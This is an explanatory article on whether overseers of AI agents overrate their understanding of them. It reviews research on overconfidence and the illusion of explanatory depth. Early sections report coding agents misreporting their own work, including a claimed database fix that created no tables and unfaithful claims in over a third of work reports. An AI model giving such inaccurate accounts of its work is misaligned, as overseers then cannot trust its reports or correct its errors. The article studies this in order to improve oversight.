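# Do people who oversee AI agents overestimate how well they understand them?

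## What does it mean to overestimate one's understanding of an AI agent?

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over several steps, with little human input between them, by using tools such as a web browser, a set of files or a programming environment. Most agents today run on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering, an agent can go on to edit a file, run the program, read the error and try again. The overseer is the person responsible for approving, monitoring or reviewing what the agent does. Often this is the user who set the task, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that such a user has to get her own work done while also judging the agent's steps. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems and expects overseers to be able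 to interpret a system's output and override it.

Overseeing an AI agent depends partly on knowing how well one understands it. An overseer has to judge when she has seen enough to approve a change, and she relies on her own sense of how much she understands. If she overestimates her understanding, she stops checking too early. Evidence that people understand agents poorly or trust them too much does not show that overseers regularly make this mistake, because either can be true of someone who knows how little she understands.

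### A database repair

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe a developer whose program kept failing because its database lacked some tables. The developer asked a coding agent to fix it. The agent added calls that were meant to create the tables at start-up, and reported that the change "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program look for them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its routine only after the developer objected. The routine had created no tables because it discarded every block of database commands that began with a comment (a note for human readers), and all of them did.

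In principle, the developer could have followed all this in the trace, which records the agent's steps, commentary and tool calls, and can include its reasoning text, its plans and the exact inputs it gave each tool. But traces are long and grow fast. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Few of them watched their agents at work, and those who did mostly skimmed. So the agent's closing report often becomes the overseer's main account of what happened.

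An agent's account of its own work is often unreliable. Yang and colleagues checked 435 work reports from real coding sessions against the agents' own records and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of them. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or failed to support it, so some may have happened to be true. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or pushed back against it. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58% of them, and that share grew over time while the overall rate of such episodes fell.

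### Predicting, explaining, recognising

"Understanding" an agent can mean at least three things, each with its own test. The first is predicting what the agent will do, which researchers can test by pausing it before a step, asking the overseer to write down what comes next, and comparing that prediction with what the agent does. The second is explaining why the agent did something. The third is recognising when its work is wrong, which researchers can test by planting known errors, called seeded faults, and checking whether the overseer finds them.

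The database case shows that being able to predict and explain an agent's action is different from recognizing that the action is wrong. Imagine an overseer who had watched the whole session. She could have correctly predicted the edit, since adding calls that create tables is the obvious response to an error about missing tables. She could also have correctly explained that the agent put the calls at start-up because the tables had to exist before anything read them. If she had then approved the change, she would still have failed the recognition test. The actual developer could tell that the repair had failed just by restarting the server, without knowing why it had failed.

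An overseer can also fail only at predicting what an agent will do. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one practitioner described approving an action expecting one thing, then watching the agent do another. Someone in that situation may still review the result without making a mistake.

Explanation is the hardest of the three to test, because there is often no known correct answer, and the agent's own account is not reliable enough to stand in for one. A developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues estimated that an agent is wrong about its own reasons in about one in ten cases, and said that it sounds confident throughout. Mitchell and colleagues go further, saying that in practice sometimes nobody can tell why an agent chose a tool or changed its plan. A test with a seeded fault does have a known answer, since the overseer either finds the fault or misses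 it. A claim that people overestimate their understanding of agents therefore needs to name the kind of understanding, and it is best supported when the test has a known answer.

Perceived understanding is how well a person says she understands an agent, and tested understanding is how well she predicts its behaviour, explains it or finds its faults. Overestimation is the amount by which perceived understanding, or confidence, exceeds tested performance, so establishing it requires both measurements. Salerno and colleagues measured only perceived understanding. Of the 115 software practitioners they surveyed, 73.0% said that they fully understood their agents' behaviour. Some may have been overconfident, but the survey did not test their understanding. It is also unclear what the respondents meant. In the same sample, 62.6% had doubted whether agents were really taking the actions they claimed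 to take, so at least 41 people reported both full understanding and such doubts. Perhaps they meant, as one interviewee explained, that they understood the output and the "observable things" but not what went on underneath, in which case many of them may have been right.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found that psychologists had been using "overconfidence" for three different errors. Overestimation, in their sense, is thinking you did better than you did, as when a student believes she got five of ten quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is ranking yourself too high against others. The student would make this error if she thought her score was the best in the class when half the class beat it. Overprecision is being too sure that a belief is accurate. Researchers usually measure it by asking people for a range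 that they are 90% certain contains some number, such as the length of the Nile. These ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

An overseer can make any of these errors without the others. She may think she caught eight of ten seeded faults when she caught five. She may know she caught five but wrongly believe her colleagues caught only three. Or she may predict how many files the agent will change on each task, say she is 90% sure her prediction is within one or two, and be wrong on half the tasks. Whether overseers overrate their understanding is mainly a question of overestimation. Evidence of overplacement can't answer it, because people often overestimate their own performance while underrating it relative to others', or the reverse.

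Moore and Healy showed this by giving 82 students 18 quizzes of ten questions each. On the hard quizzes, the students got 0.71 questions right on average and thought they had got 1.50. On the easy quizzes, they got 8.86 right and thought they had got 8.64. Yet they wrongly thought they had done better than others on the easy quizzes and worse than others on the hard ones.

People can overestimate how well they did without being vain, because they have only a rough impression of their performance and adjust it towards what they expected beforehand. Someone who expected to get five right but feels that she got one will guess a little above one, allowing for the chance that the feeling is off. This adjustment is sensible, but after a hard quiz it produces estimates that are too high on average. The same logic should hold for oversight. Overseers will tend to overestimate themselves in a study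 that uses only very well hidden faults, and may underestimate themselves in one with glaring faults. Neither result on its own would show a general tendency to do one or the other.

The usual method, asking people how sure they are of each answer, has another problem. When a question has only two possible answers, being too sure that you got it right is both overestimation and overprecision, and no analysis can separate them. Whether an agent's work is correct or faulty is such a question. Asking reviewers afterwards how many of their verdicts were right, as Moore and Healy did with their quizzes, reduces the problem.

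### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of judgements that prove correct. Suppose a reviewer gives verdicts on 20 pieces of an agent's work and says each time that she is 85% sure. If she were well calibrated, she would be right on 17 of them. She is right on only 12, or 60%, so her confidence exceeds her accuracy by 25 percentage points. If she had said 60% every time, her calibration would have been perfect, with the same 12 correct verdicts.

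Whether the reviewer says 85% or 60% every time, her confidence can't help her pick out the eight verdicts that need a second look. It has no discrimination, which is the degree to which confidence is higher on correct judgements than on wrong ones. A colleague might also get 12 right, but say 95% on those and 70% on the eight she gets wrong. Her average confidence is also 85%, so she overestimates herself by the same 25 points. But a simple rule like "get a second opinion on anything below 90%" would catch all eight of her errors. The colleague is therefore a much safer overseer, even though their average confidence is the same.

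### Trust, automation bias and inattention

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as an attitude, the expectation that another party, human or machine, will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you are vulnerable. They argue that trust guides people's reliance on machines when complexity makes a complete understanding impractical. It is therefore ordinary to trust a machine without understanding it. A developer who had to review code that used an unfamiliar library told Dhanorkar and colleagues, "I usually will have to trust the model." That may be unwise, but it is not overestimation, since the developer claims no understanding. Another developer came closer to overestimation. After shipping a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier, they said "I'm not a judge of Go" but also reported that every line had "looked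 legit".

The term "calibration" can be confusing because it is used for both trust and confidence. Lee and See use it for the match between a person's trust and the machine's capabilities, and they call trust that exceeds those capabilities overtrust. Calibration of confidence is the match between a person's confidence and her own record. An overseer could trust an agent exactly as much as it deserves and still be badly wrong about her ability to notice when it fails. A sceptic who is certain that she knows the agent's weak spots but keeps rejecting good work also overestimates her understanding of it.

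Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice against other evidence, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. A developer would show this bias if they saw the missing-table errors return but closed the task anyway because the agent had reported success. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments with automated systems and decision aids, finds the bias in both novices and experts and concludes that attention plays a central role in it. But the term describes what people do with advice, not what they believe about their own understanding.

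Inattention is different from overestimating one's understanding. Among practitioners who answered questions on permission requests for Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% said they had become less careful with these requests over time. Someone who clicks through the prompts and admits it has not overestimated their understanding. People can also pay attention and still misjudge what they have learned. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), most of the programmers observed made extra checks and stayed confident even after missing defects. An approved fault looks much the same whether the overseer was inattentive or overconfident, so to tell these causes apart, a researcher has to ask overseers what they believe before they learn the answer.

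### When an overseer stops looking

The distinction matters because an overseer who mistakenly thinks she understands an agent sees no reason to ask a colleague, run another test or withhold approval. An overseer who knows she doesn't understand it has a reason to do these things, though she may be too busy.

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that several developers treated the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it had done, and several took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. "I just look at the plan," one said. The researchers defend these habits as necessary adaptations, with some justification, since nobody can read everything an agent produces. But developers get no warning when these habits fail. In the database repair, the plan was sensible and the edits were genuine, so an overseer could have compared them, found that they matched, and felt that she understood the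 fix.

Errors of this sort are also hard to count afterwards. Yang and colleagues found that when developers did challenge a false or unsupported claim, resolving it took a modest effort, on average 4.3 more user messages and about 13 minutes of recorded agent time. Tang and colleagues likewise counted only the breakdowns that a developer objected to in the conversation. An overseer who is satisfied with her understanding doesn't object, so her mistakes don't appear in a record of complaints. Finding them requires studies in which someone else already knows where the faults are.

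## Why do people think they understand mechanisms and causes better than they do?

People often believe they can explain how something works in more detail than they can. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth and have studied it mostly with ordinary objects such as zippers, toilets and ballpoint pens. These experiments are the main reason to suspect that overseers might overrate their understanding of an agent. But most of the experiments compare two ratings that people give of their own understanding, without testing what they know.

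### The original experiments

Rozenblit and Keil first studied the illusion in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002). *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes their method. Participants first learned to rate their understanding from 1 to 7 by seeing what people with a shallow, a partial and a deep understanding of a crossbow could say about it. They then rated how well they understood 48 things, including zippers and can openers. For four of the 48, they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step caused the next, and rated their understanding again. Next, they answered a diagnostic question that they could get right only if they understood the mechanism. Finally, they read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding once more.

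According to Steven Sloman, a psychologist whom Cook interviewed for *You Do Not Think Alone*, the first ratings averaged about the middle of the scale and fell after people tried to explain. The fall was moderate, and Johnson and colleagues later put it at 0.49 standard deviations, using data from the second and third of the original studies. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a typical rating after the explanation would be at about the 31st percentile of the earlier ratings.

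The fall was much smaller, or absent, when Rozenblit and Keil asked people about national capitals, the plots of films, and procedures such as cooking pasta. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, describe the illusion as absent for procedures and much smaller for facts and stories than for mechanisms. Rozenblit and Keil concluded that they had found something more specific than ordinary overconfidence. One plausible reason is that people can quickly check whether they know a fact or a recipe. Someone who wonders whether she knows the capital of Peru can try to recall it. But few people ever have to explain how a zipper works, and a vague picture of teeth locking together can feel like enough.

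A fall in people's ratings of their own understanding shows overestimation only if the second rating is more accurate than the first. The diagnostic question and the expert's explanation gave participants some way to judge that. The version that has since become standard omits both, so people only rate their understanding, explain the mechanism and rate themselves again. Separate evidence suggests that people's knowledge of everyday mechanisms is poor. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (Zemla and Corral, 2024) cites a study by Lawson in which most people, including many experts, could not correctly draw or pick out the position of a bicycle's pedals, chain and frame. The second ratings are therefore probably more accurate, but it is hard to tell from ratings alone how accurate they are.

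### Knowing what a thing does

On the traditional account, people grasp the general outline of a cause and mistake this for knowing the details. Gaviria and Corredor give the example of someone who knows which natural disasters are associated with climate change and so assumes she understands how it works, although she could not describe what greenhouse gases do to infrared light.

With devices, the outline is often just the function. A person who uses a pen every day may answer a question about how it works as if it were about how to use it. Zemla and Corral point out that English makes this confusion more likely, since someone who can't pair a phone with a speaker may ask "How does this work?" and want instructions rather than an explanation of radio waves.

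In one experiment, 329 students rated their understanding of 41 devices, from a stapler to a car. Half saw each device whole, and the others saw it with its parts exposed, such as a car with the bonnet open or a stapler in six pieces. The average rating was 5.37 out of 7 among those who saw whole devices and 4.22 among those who saw the parts. The difference appeared for every device except a spray bottle. In a second experiment without pictures, people who had just answered true-or-false questions about mechanisms rated their understanding lower than people who had answered questions about functions.

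Neither experiment shows which group judged itself more accurately. But a gap of more than a point between similar people rating the same stapler is larger than many of the drops in ratings that researchers have found after asking people to explain how something works. A single rating of understanding therefore depends heavily on what the person takes "understanding" to mean. The same problem affects the survey of practitioners by Salerno and colleagues.

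Confusing function with mechanism can't be the whole cause, because Rozenblit and Keil also found the illusion for natural phenomena such as tides and earthquakes, which have no function. The illusion was perhaps a little weaker for these than for devices, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and they judged the confusion to be a small factor. They also found that people rated their understanding of a device higher when it had more visible parts relative to hidden ones. People may mistake seeing a part for knowing what it does. However, devices with mostly visible parts also tend to have fewer parts, so people may really understand them better.

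Alter, Oppenheimer and Zemla (2010) proposed that people overrate their understanding because they think about objects abstractly, which hides the gaps in what they know. Zemla and Corral describe two of their experiments. In one, some people rated how well they understood how a ballpoint pen works, and others rated how well they understood how its parts enable it to work. The second group gave lower first ratings, and their ratings fell less after they gave an explanation. In the other experiment, people first wrote about either why or how they do things like driving a car or getting dressed, to make them think abstractly or concretely. This changed the size of the illusion but not the first ratings. That result doesn't fit the theory well, because if abstract thinking inflates people's sense of what they know, it should do so before they explain anything. Zemla and Corral suggest that the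 first ratings didn't change because describing how to drive is too unlike describing how an engine works, and because everyone had already learned from the training example what kind of understanding to rate.

People can also feel that they understand something better without having learned anything about it. In *Uninformative photos can increase people's perceived knowledge of complicated processes*, people who saw a photo of a rainbow believed they knew more about how rainbows form. The researchers suspect that a photo makes thoughts about the subject come more easily, and that people mistake this ease for knowledge. Zemla and Corral cite another experiment, in which people watched a video of a pilot landing a plane. A professional pilot called the video "100% useless", but people who watched it became more confident that they could land a plane safely themselves.

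### Counting other people's knowledge as one's own

People rely on others for most of what they know about the world, and Sloman has argued that they lose track of the boundary between their own knowledge and other people's. Sloman and Rabb (2016), in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, tested this with invented natural phenomena, such as a new kind of glowing rock and a weather system with helium rain. Some participants read that scientists understood the phenomenon, and others read that scientists did not yet understand it. Neither group received an explanation, so any difference in how they rated their own understanding had to come from what they believed about the scientists.

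The first experiment had 69 participants. Their ratings of their own understanding were generally low but consistently higher when scientists understood the phenomenon, the Association for Psychological Science reports in *Believing That Others Understand Helps Us Feel That We Do, Too*. In the second experiment, the effect disappeared if the scientists were keeping their explanation secret. People seem to count others' knowledge as their own only when they think they could access it.

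To test whether people were taking the scientists' success as a sign that the phenomenon was simple, the researchers told participants that it was easy or hard to grasp. The effect remained. They also tested whether people were mistaking the short description for an explanation. In a final experiment with 257 people, described by Brown University (2016), where Sloman works, they cut the descriptions down and reminded readers that a description is not an explanation. The average rating was still higher when scientists understood the phenomenon (2.10) than when they did not (1.90). *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, by Fullerton, Sloman and Chan, found the effect in China as well.

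These are careful experiments, but a difference of 0.20 points is small. The effect may be larger for things people already half understand, but experiments with invented phenomena can't test this. So far, borrowed knowledge seems to slightly raise people's ratings of their own understanding, but it doesn't explain why they rate their understanding of zippers at the middle of the scale.

Being able to look up answers may have a similar effect. In Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), people asked to look up explanations on the internet, such as how a zipper works, rated their ability to explain unrelated matters higher than people who had not searched. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* extends the point to answers from AI, and predicts that illusions of understanding will grow as these answers become easier to get. The prediction is reasonable, but it is an extrapolation. Later experiments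 on AI explanations test it more directly.

People may also overrate their knowledge of things they feel they ought to know. In an earlier series of studies, Gaviria and Corredor found that the illusion was larger for topics that people considered more desirable to know about. In their 2024 study of 255 students, which used events from the students' national history, desirability had no direct effect. Making some students hold dot patterns and syllables in memory while they gave their first ratings under time pressure had no direct effect either. Students who did worse on the memory tasks had larger illusions, but only an exploratory analysis showed this. The idea could apply to overseers, who are expected to understand the agents they oversee, but the evidence for it is mixed.

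### Seeing causes that are not there

In all these cases people lack detail about a mechanism that exists. They can also be confident about a cause that doesn't. Matute and colleagues (2015), in *Illusions of causality*, discuss experiments in which people judge whether one event causes another when the two are unrelated. Suppose that 100 patients have an illness. Eighty take a drug, and 64 of them recover. The other 20 take nothing, and 16 of them recover. The usual measure of the drug's effect is the difference between the two recovery rates:

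64/80 − 16/20 = 0.80 − 0.80 = 0.

Even when a drug has no effect, people who see patients one after another tend to conclude that it works, especially when most patients take it and most get better. They most often see patients who took the drug and recovered, and they see few who didn't take it.

Someone who works with a generally successful agent is in much the same position. She might add "check your work carefully" to nearly every request and find that the agent succeeds four times out of five. She can't tell whether the phrase helps unless she sometimes leaves it out. She may still come to believe that she has learned how the agent responds to instructions, and that belief becomes part of her mental model, the picture she uses to predict what the agent will do.

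Giving people correct information about causes doesn't always help. Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020), in *How causal information affects decisions*, asked 1,718 people what one thing a new student should do to avoid gaining weight. Of those who saw only the question, 88.8% chose the correct answer, a healthy diet. Of those who also received an accurate account of what affects body weight, 82.7% answered correctly if the account was a text and 80.1% if it was a diagram.

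The effect reversed when the subject was unfamiliar. On a question about managing type 2 diabetes, a diagram raised the share of correct answers from 69.9% to 86.6% among people who did not have the disease. Among the 23 people who did, the share fell from 61.5% to 50.0%, but the fall was not statistically significant. Zheng and colleagues suspect that people with experience have their own picture of the causes and struggle to fit new information into it. People can use causal information when they have no such picture, and they got about 80% of questions right when the problems concerned imaginary factories, robots and aliens. But on a question about retirement savings, causal information lowered accuracy from 70.3% to 58.0%, and the drop did not depend reliably on how experienced people were or how much they thought they knew, so prior beliefs remain a plausible but unproven explanation.

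These results mostly aren't evidence of overestimation. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the experiments and also asked people how confident they were, confidence moved in the same direction as accuracy. On the weight question, the diagram made people less accurate and cut the share who were very confident from 82.6% to 69.5%. Among people without experience, the diagram improved accuracy on the diabetes question and raised the very confident share from 41.7% to 68.8%.

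The last experiment comes closer to the question. People rated their knowledge of diabetes management and personal finance against others of their age before answering anything, and later took short tests on both. The ratings had no reliable relation to test scores for finance, and for diabetes, people who rated themselves higher did very slightly worse. People with experience of either subject also rated themselves higher, yet those with experience of diabetes scored slightly lower on that test. Zheng and colleagues conclude that people may be confusing experience with proficiency. Because these ratings compare oneself with others, they strictly concern overplacement. Confidence in a particular answer was more informative. Among people who saw the diabetes diagram, 93.5% of those who were very confident were right, against 71.4% of those who were only somewhat confident. A person's general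 sense of knowing a subject may be a much poorer guide than her confidence in one judgement about it.

### What does the fall in ratings measure?

*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) found that explaining one thing also affects how well people think they understand other, unrelated things. Participants rated their understanding of six things, explained one of them, and then re-rated all six. In the first two experiments, all six were devices. In the third, they were two devices, two natural phenomena and two political or economic questions, such as how trade with China affects the average American. The usual explanation of the original result doesn't account for this finding. It holds that trying to explain a zipper exposes the gaps in people's knowledge of zippers, which should not affect how well they think they understand snow.

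The first experiment, with 240 people, had no comparison group. In the second and third, with 327 and 264 people, some participants copied out a paragraph describing a bedroom instead of explaining anything. The average ratings were as follows.

| Experiment | What people re-rated | First rating | Second rating | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The thing they explained | 3.99 | 3.60 | 0.39 |
| 1 | The things they did not explain | 3.99 | 3.45 | 0.54 |
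| 2 | The thing they explained | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 |
| 2 | The things they did not explain | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 |
| 2 | All six, after copying a text | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 |
| 3 | The thing they explained | 4.07 | 3.86 | 0.21 |
| 3 | The things they did not explain | 4.01 | 3.59 | 0.42 |
| 3 | All six, after copying a text | 4.10 | 3.95 | 0.15 |

Ratings fell even among people who had only copied a text, so part of the classic effect comes from rating oneself twice. Rating twice accounts for about half of the fall for the explained device in the second experiment and most of it in the third. In the third, subtracting the comparison group's fall leaves 0.06 points for the explained item and 0.27 for the others. Meyers and colleagues warn against concluding that explaining a different item lowers a rating more than explaining the item itself, because the pattern varied from item to item. Also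 in the third experiment, 119 people finished the explanation task and 145 finished the copying task, which suggests that some people gave up when asked to explain.

Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* found a similar spread in 69 students who rated their understanding of twelve devices and explained six. Ratings fell for all twelve, and fell further for the six the students had not explained. Meyers and colleagues had collected the second ratings on a single page, which may have encouraged people to adjust them together. Wilson's students gave theirs one at a time, and the spread still appeared. But they re-rated the unexplained devices last, after writing six explanations, so the larger fall may reflect accumulated discouragement.

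Some evidence suggests that explaining something teaches people about that particular thing, as well as making them humbler about their understanding in general. Wilson's students lowered their rating of how well they understood a device more when their explanation of it contained fewer causal links, and when they judged it less complete. The quality of their explanations did not reliably predict how far they lowered their ratings for the other devices. Wilson and Marsh had earlier found the same kind of link between poor explanations and larger falls in *Perceptions of Explanation Completeness Help Decrease Knowledge Overestimation*. In the third experiment by Meyers and colleagues, people who explained speedometers or snow felt that they understood that one thing better afterward, but lowered their ratings for the rest.

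That wider revision may be sensible. If someone rates her understanding of six devices at 4, tries to explain one, and decides that 3 would have been fairer, she has some reason to think she overrated the other five. Because ratings also fall for other items, a lower rating for one device is poor evidence of a gap in knowledge of that device, but the first ratings may still have been too high. Someone who rated her understanding of snow correctly, but lowers that rating after failing to explain a zipper, has become less accurate. Telling these cases apart would require testing what people know about snow, which these experiments did not do.

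#### Statistical artefacts and guessing the purpose

Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain the fall. Extreme scores are partly due to chance, so the next score is usually less extreme. If researchers re-tested only the devices that people had rated 6 or 7, the ratings would fall for this reason alone. But Meyers and colleagues re-tested every item, and the average still fell. Regression should leave that average roughly unchanged, because it raises low ratings as well as lowering high ones.

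Wilson tried to settle the matter by asking 133 students to come back about a week later. Their ratings of how well they understood the devices they had explained had recovered slightly but were still below the original level, which she takes as evidence that they had really reassessed their knowledge. But no group rated the devices twice without explaining any, so some of the lasting fall may come from rating them repeatedly. The students also rated their understanding of new devices, such as a humidifier, about as low. Wilson suggests that their caution had spread to things they had never considered. The new devices may also just be harder to understand, and the study can't rule this out because nobody rated them without having gone through the first session.

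Participants may also change their ratings because they guess what the researcher wants. Being asked the same question twice can suggest that their first answer was too high, especially when they have just written a bad explanation. Having participants copy a text instead controls for the repeated question but not for the bad explanation. Meyers and colleagues reply that people who were trying to please should have moved all their ratings in the same direction, but ratings for speedometers and snow rose. This reply is fair, though it rests on two items.

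Finally, ratings may fall because people change their minds about what "understand" means. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz argue that people misread the first rating question. Someone who takes it to be about using a device, and then has to write out a causal chain, will sensibly give a lower rating the second time. Meyers and colleagues tried to prevent this in their later experiments by defining understanding as being able to describe each step and how it causes the next, but ratings still fell. However, first ratings for the same six devices were about half a point lower in the second experiment, which included the definition, than in the first, which didn't. The definition may have removed some of the apparent overestimation before anyone explained anything, though this evidence is only suggestive because the two experiments had different participants.

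#### How well the finding has held up

The basic fall in ratings replicates well. Meyers and colleagues found it three times and Wilson twice, and other researchers have reported it for mental disorders, historical events and public policies. Claims about its consequences have held up less well. In *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) found that people who explained how a policy would work rated their understanding lower and took more moderate positions, while people who listed reasons for their view did neither. In 2021, Crawford and Ruscio reported three failed attempts to reproduce the shift towards moderation. People can apparently become less confident in their understanding of a subject without changing what they think or do about it. This is a serious concern for oversight, because making overseers humbler doesn't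 help if they approve the same changes as before.

### Which of these conditions does an overseer meet?

The illusion is strongest for causal systems with an obvious function but hidden workings. An AI agent fits this description well. An overseer can see that it fixes bugs or books flights, and can learn to use it within a day, but she sees little of the process that turns her request into actions. She also seldom has to explain a change before approving it, so she may never experience the difficulty of explaining that leads people in laboratory studies to lower their ratings of their own understanding.

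She can also ask the agent why it did something, and it will produce an answer, whether or not the answer is correct. Going by Sloman and Rabb's results, access to an explanation may by itself make her feel that she understands the agent a little more. But the effect they found depended on someone understanding the phenomenon, and according to Mitchell and colleagues, that is not always true of agents. The effect should therefore be weaker for an overseer who knows this than for one who assumes that the agent's makers understand it fully.

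Someone overseeing an agent meets the conditions for causal illusions when the agent usually succeeds and she gives it similar instructions each time. This probably describes a lot of routine work. It describes testing less well, because testers deliberately vary their instructions.

Other conditions that produce this overconfidence apply only partly to a developer overseeing an agent. People have used zippers since childhood and rarely find out that they can't explain them, whereas agents are new and sometimes fail visibly. A developer who restarts her server and still sees the old error learns that something she believed was wrong. She gets no such correction from a silent defect, which triggers no error message or failed check.

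People judge their knowledge of procedures, such as recipes, fairly well, but they are worse at judging their knowledge of mechanisms. A trace is largely a procedure, a list of the steps the agent took. An overseer who has read one, as in the database repair, may therefore be good at judging whether she knows what the agent did but poor at judging whether she knows why those steps should work.

An overseer who greatly overestimates how well she can explain an agent may still oversee it well. Zemla and Corral observe that people don't need to understand a bicycle completely to ride it, or to find out that it won't go because the chain is loose. Similarly, the overseer might still be right about how many of the agent's faults she catches. None of the experiments with zippers, snow or helium rain measured how accurately people judge their ability to catch faults.

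## Do people know when they do not understand a machine?

Experiments that apply the method of the zipper studies to decisions provide some of the best evidence that overseers do not overrate their understanding. Participants said they understood an algorithm, a computer procedure that turns information into a decision, less well than they understood a human expert doing the same job. When they tried to explain how each one worked, their ratings also usually fell less for the algorithm than for the expert. If people approach AI agents in the same way, overseers may already know how little they understand them.

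### Doctors, judges and algorithms

*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) reports five experiments on medical decisions with 2,699 people. In the first, some participants rated how well they understood the way a doctor checks skin scans for cancer, and others rated how well they understood the way an algorithm does it. All of them then tried to explain the process and rated their understanding again. On a seven-point scale, the average rating fell from about 5.1 to 4.5 for the doctor, but only from about 4.0 to 3.8 for the algorithm.

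Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, found much the same pattern in three other settings: a judge estimating whether a defendant will reoffend, a radiologist reading a scan, and a recruiter assessing a video interview. According to Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable*, participants claimed to understand the human better than the machine in all three, and in some cases the difference disappeared once people had tried to explain.

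Bonezzi and colleagues think the cause is projection. Most people can imagine how they would size up a defendant, and they assume that a judge does something similar, but they have no such starting point for an algorithm. The researchers tested this in two experiments with 400 online participants each. In the first, some people read that ordinary people are good at predicting who will reoffend, and others read that they are very bad at it. If people use their own reasoning to understand judges, what they read should change their ratings for the judge but not for the algorithm. In the second, some people first wrote about how fundamentally different they were from a radiologist, or from an algorithm, which should discourage projection. The average ratings were as follows, with small discrepancies due to rounding.

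| What participants read or wrote first | Decision-maker | Before explaining | After explaining | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting reoffending is easy | Judge | 4.64 | 3.26 | 1.38 |
| Predicting reoffending is easy | Algorithm | 3.96 | 3.23 | 0.72 |
| Predicting reoffending is hard | Judge | 3.76 | 3.29 | 0.48 |
| Predicting reoffending is hard | Algorithm | 3.99 | 3.08 | 0.91 |
| No writing about differences | Radiologist | 4.17 | 3.11 | 1.06 |
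| No writing about differences | Algorithm | 3.23 | 2.72 | 0.51 |
| How they differ from the decision-maker | Radiologist | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| How they differ from the decision-maker | Algorithm | 3.51 | 2.86 | 0.65 |

Both results fit the projection account. Reading that the task was easy rather than hard raised the first rating for the judge by almost a point but did not change the rating for the algorithm. Writing about differences lowered the first rating for the radiologist by almost a point but did not reliably change the rating for the algorithm.

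These experiments show that people overrate their understanding of other people more than their understanding of algorithms, but not that they judge their understanding of algorithms correctly. Ratings for the algorithm fell in every condition, by between 0.51 and 0.91 points. Where the researchers had discouraged projection, they fell slightly further than the ratings for the human, but the difference was not reliable.

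As in many of the zipper studies, there was no control group that rated its understanding twice without explaining anything, and no test of what participants knew. The size of the drops in ratings is therefore hard to interpret. These weaknesses are less likely to explain the difference between humans and algorithms, because they applied to both sets of ratings.

When people think they don't understand algorithms, this seems to affect what they want from them. In three further experiments with about 200 people each, participants insisted more strongly that an algorithm should have to explain its decision than that a judge, recruiter or radiologist should. In another, 300 people imagined that they had applied for a job and failed the screening. They rated their understanding at 5.61 for a recruiter and 4.09 for an algorithm, and their trust in the decision at 4.05 and 2.88. Bonezzi and colleagues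 attribute 0.44 points of the 1.18-point gap in trust to the gap in perceived understanding. That estimate is correlational, and Young gives another reason to trust experts, which is that a judge has had to succeed in a long and competitive career. Still, an overseer who thinks she doesn't understand a machine should demand reasons.

### When the machine writes like a colleague

Participants in these experiments read short descriptions that did little more than mention an algorithm, and they never used one. An overseer may work with an AI agent all day, and the agent produces fluent first-person sentences about what it plans to do and why. On a seven-point scale, people rated their similarity to a radiologist at 4.59 and to an algorithm at 3.28. The projection account implies that if they felt as similar to an agent as they do to a radiologist, they might project their own reasoning onto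 it too, and lose the modesty they show about how well they understand algorithms.

This is only a prediction, because Bonezzi and colleagues made human experts seem less similar to the participants but never made a machine seem more similar. Familiarity could also have the opposite effect, since an agent sometimes fails in ways that no colleague would. A direct test would give two groups the same agent and the same work, with conversational commentary for one group and a bare log for the other, and would measure both how well people think they understand the agent and how well they do when tested.

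There is better evidence on the related question of what people infer about a language model after seeing it answer a question. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements across 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, a small language model trained on the survey could predict the changes fairly well. It predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

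These inferences often misled people about the models of the time. Participants saw Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly track three people as they swapped positions in a football match. This made them more confident that it would correctly answer an almost identically worded question, but it got that one wrong. Such an inference would be reasonable about a person, since someone who can follow one set of swaps can usually follow another.

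Vafa and colleagues then scored how well people's expectations matched the performance of eight models. Let *b* be the probability that a person gives to the model answering correctly, as estimated from the survey. A question earns *b* points if the model gets it right and *α*(1 − *b*) points if the model gets it wrong. Dividing the total by the highest possible total gives a score between 0 and 1. The weight *α* stands for the cost of mistakes, and it corresponds to a person who uses the model only when *b* is at least

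*α* / (1 + *α*).

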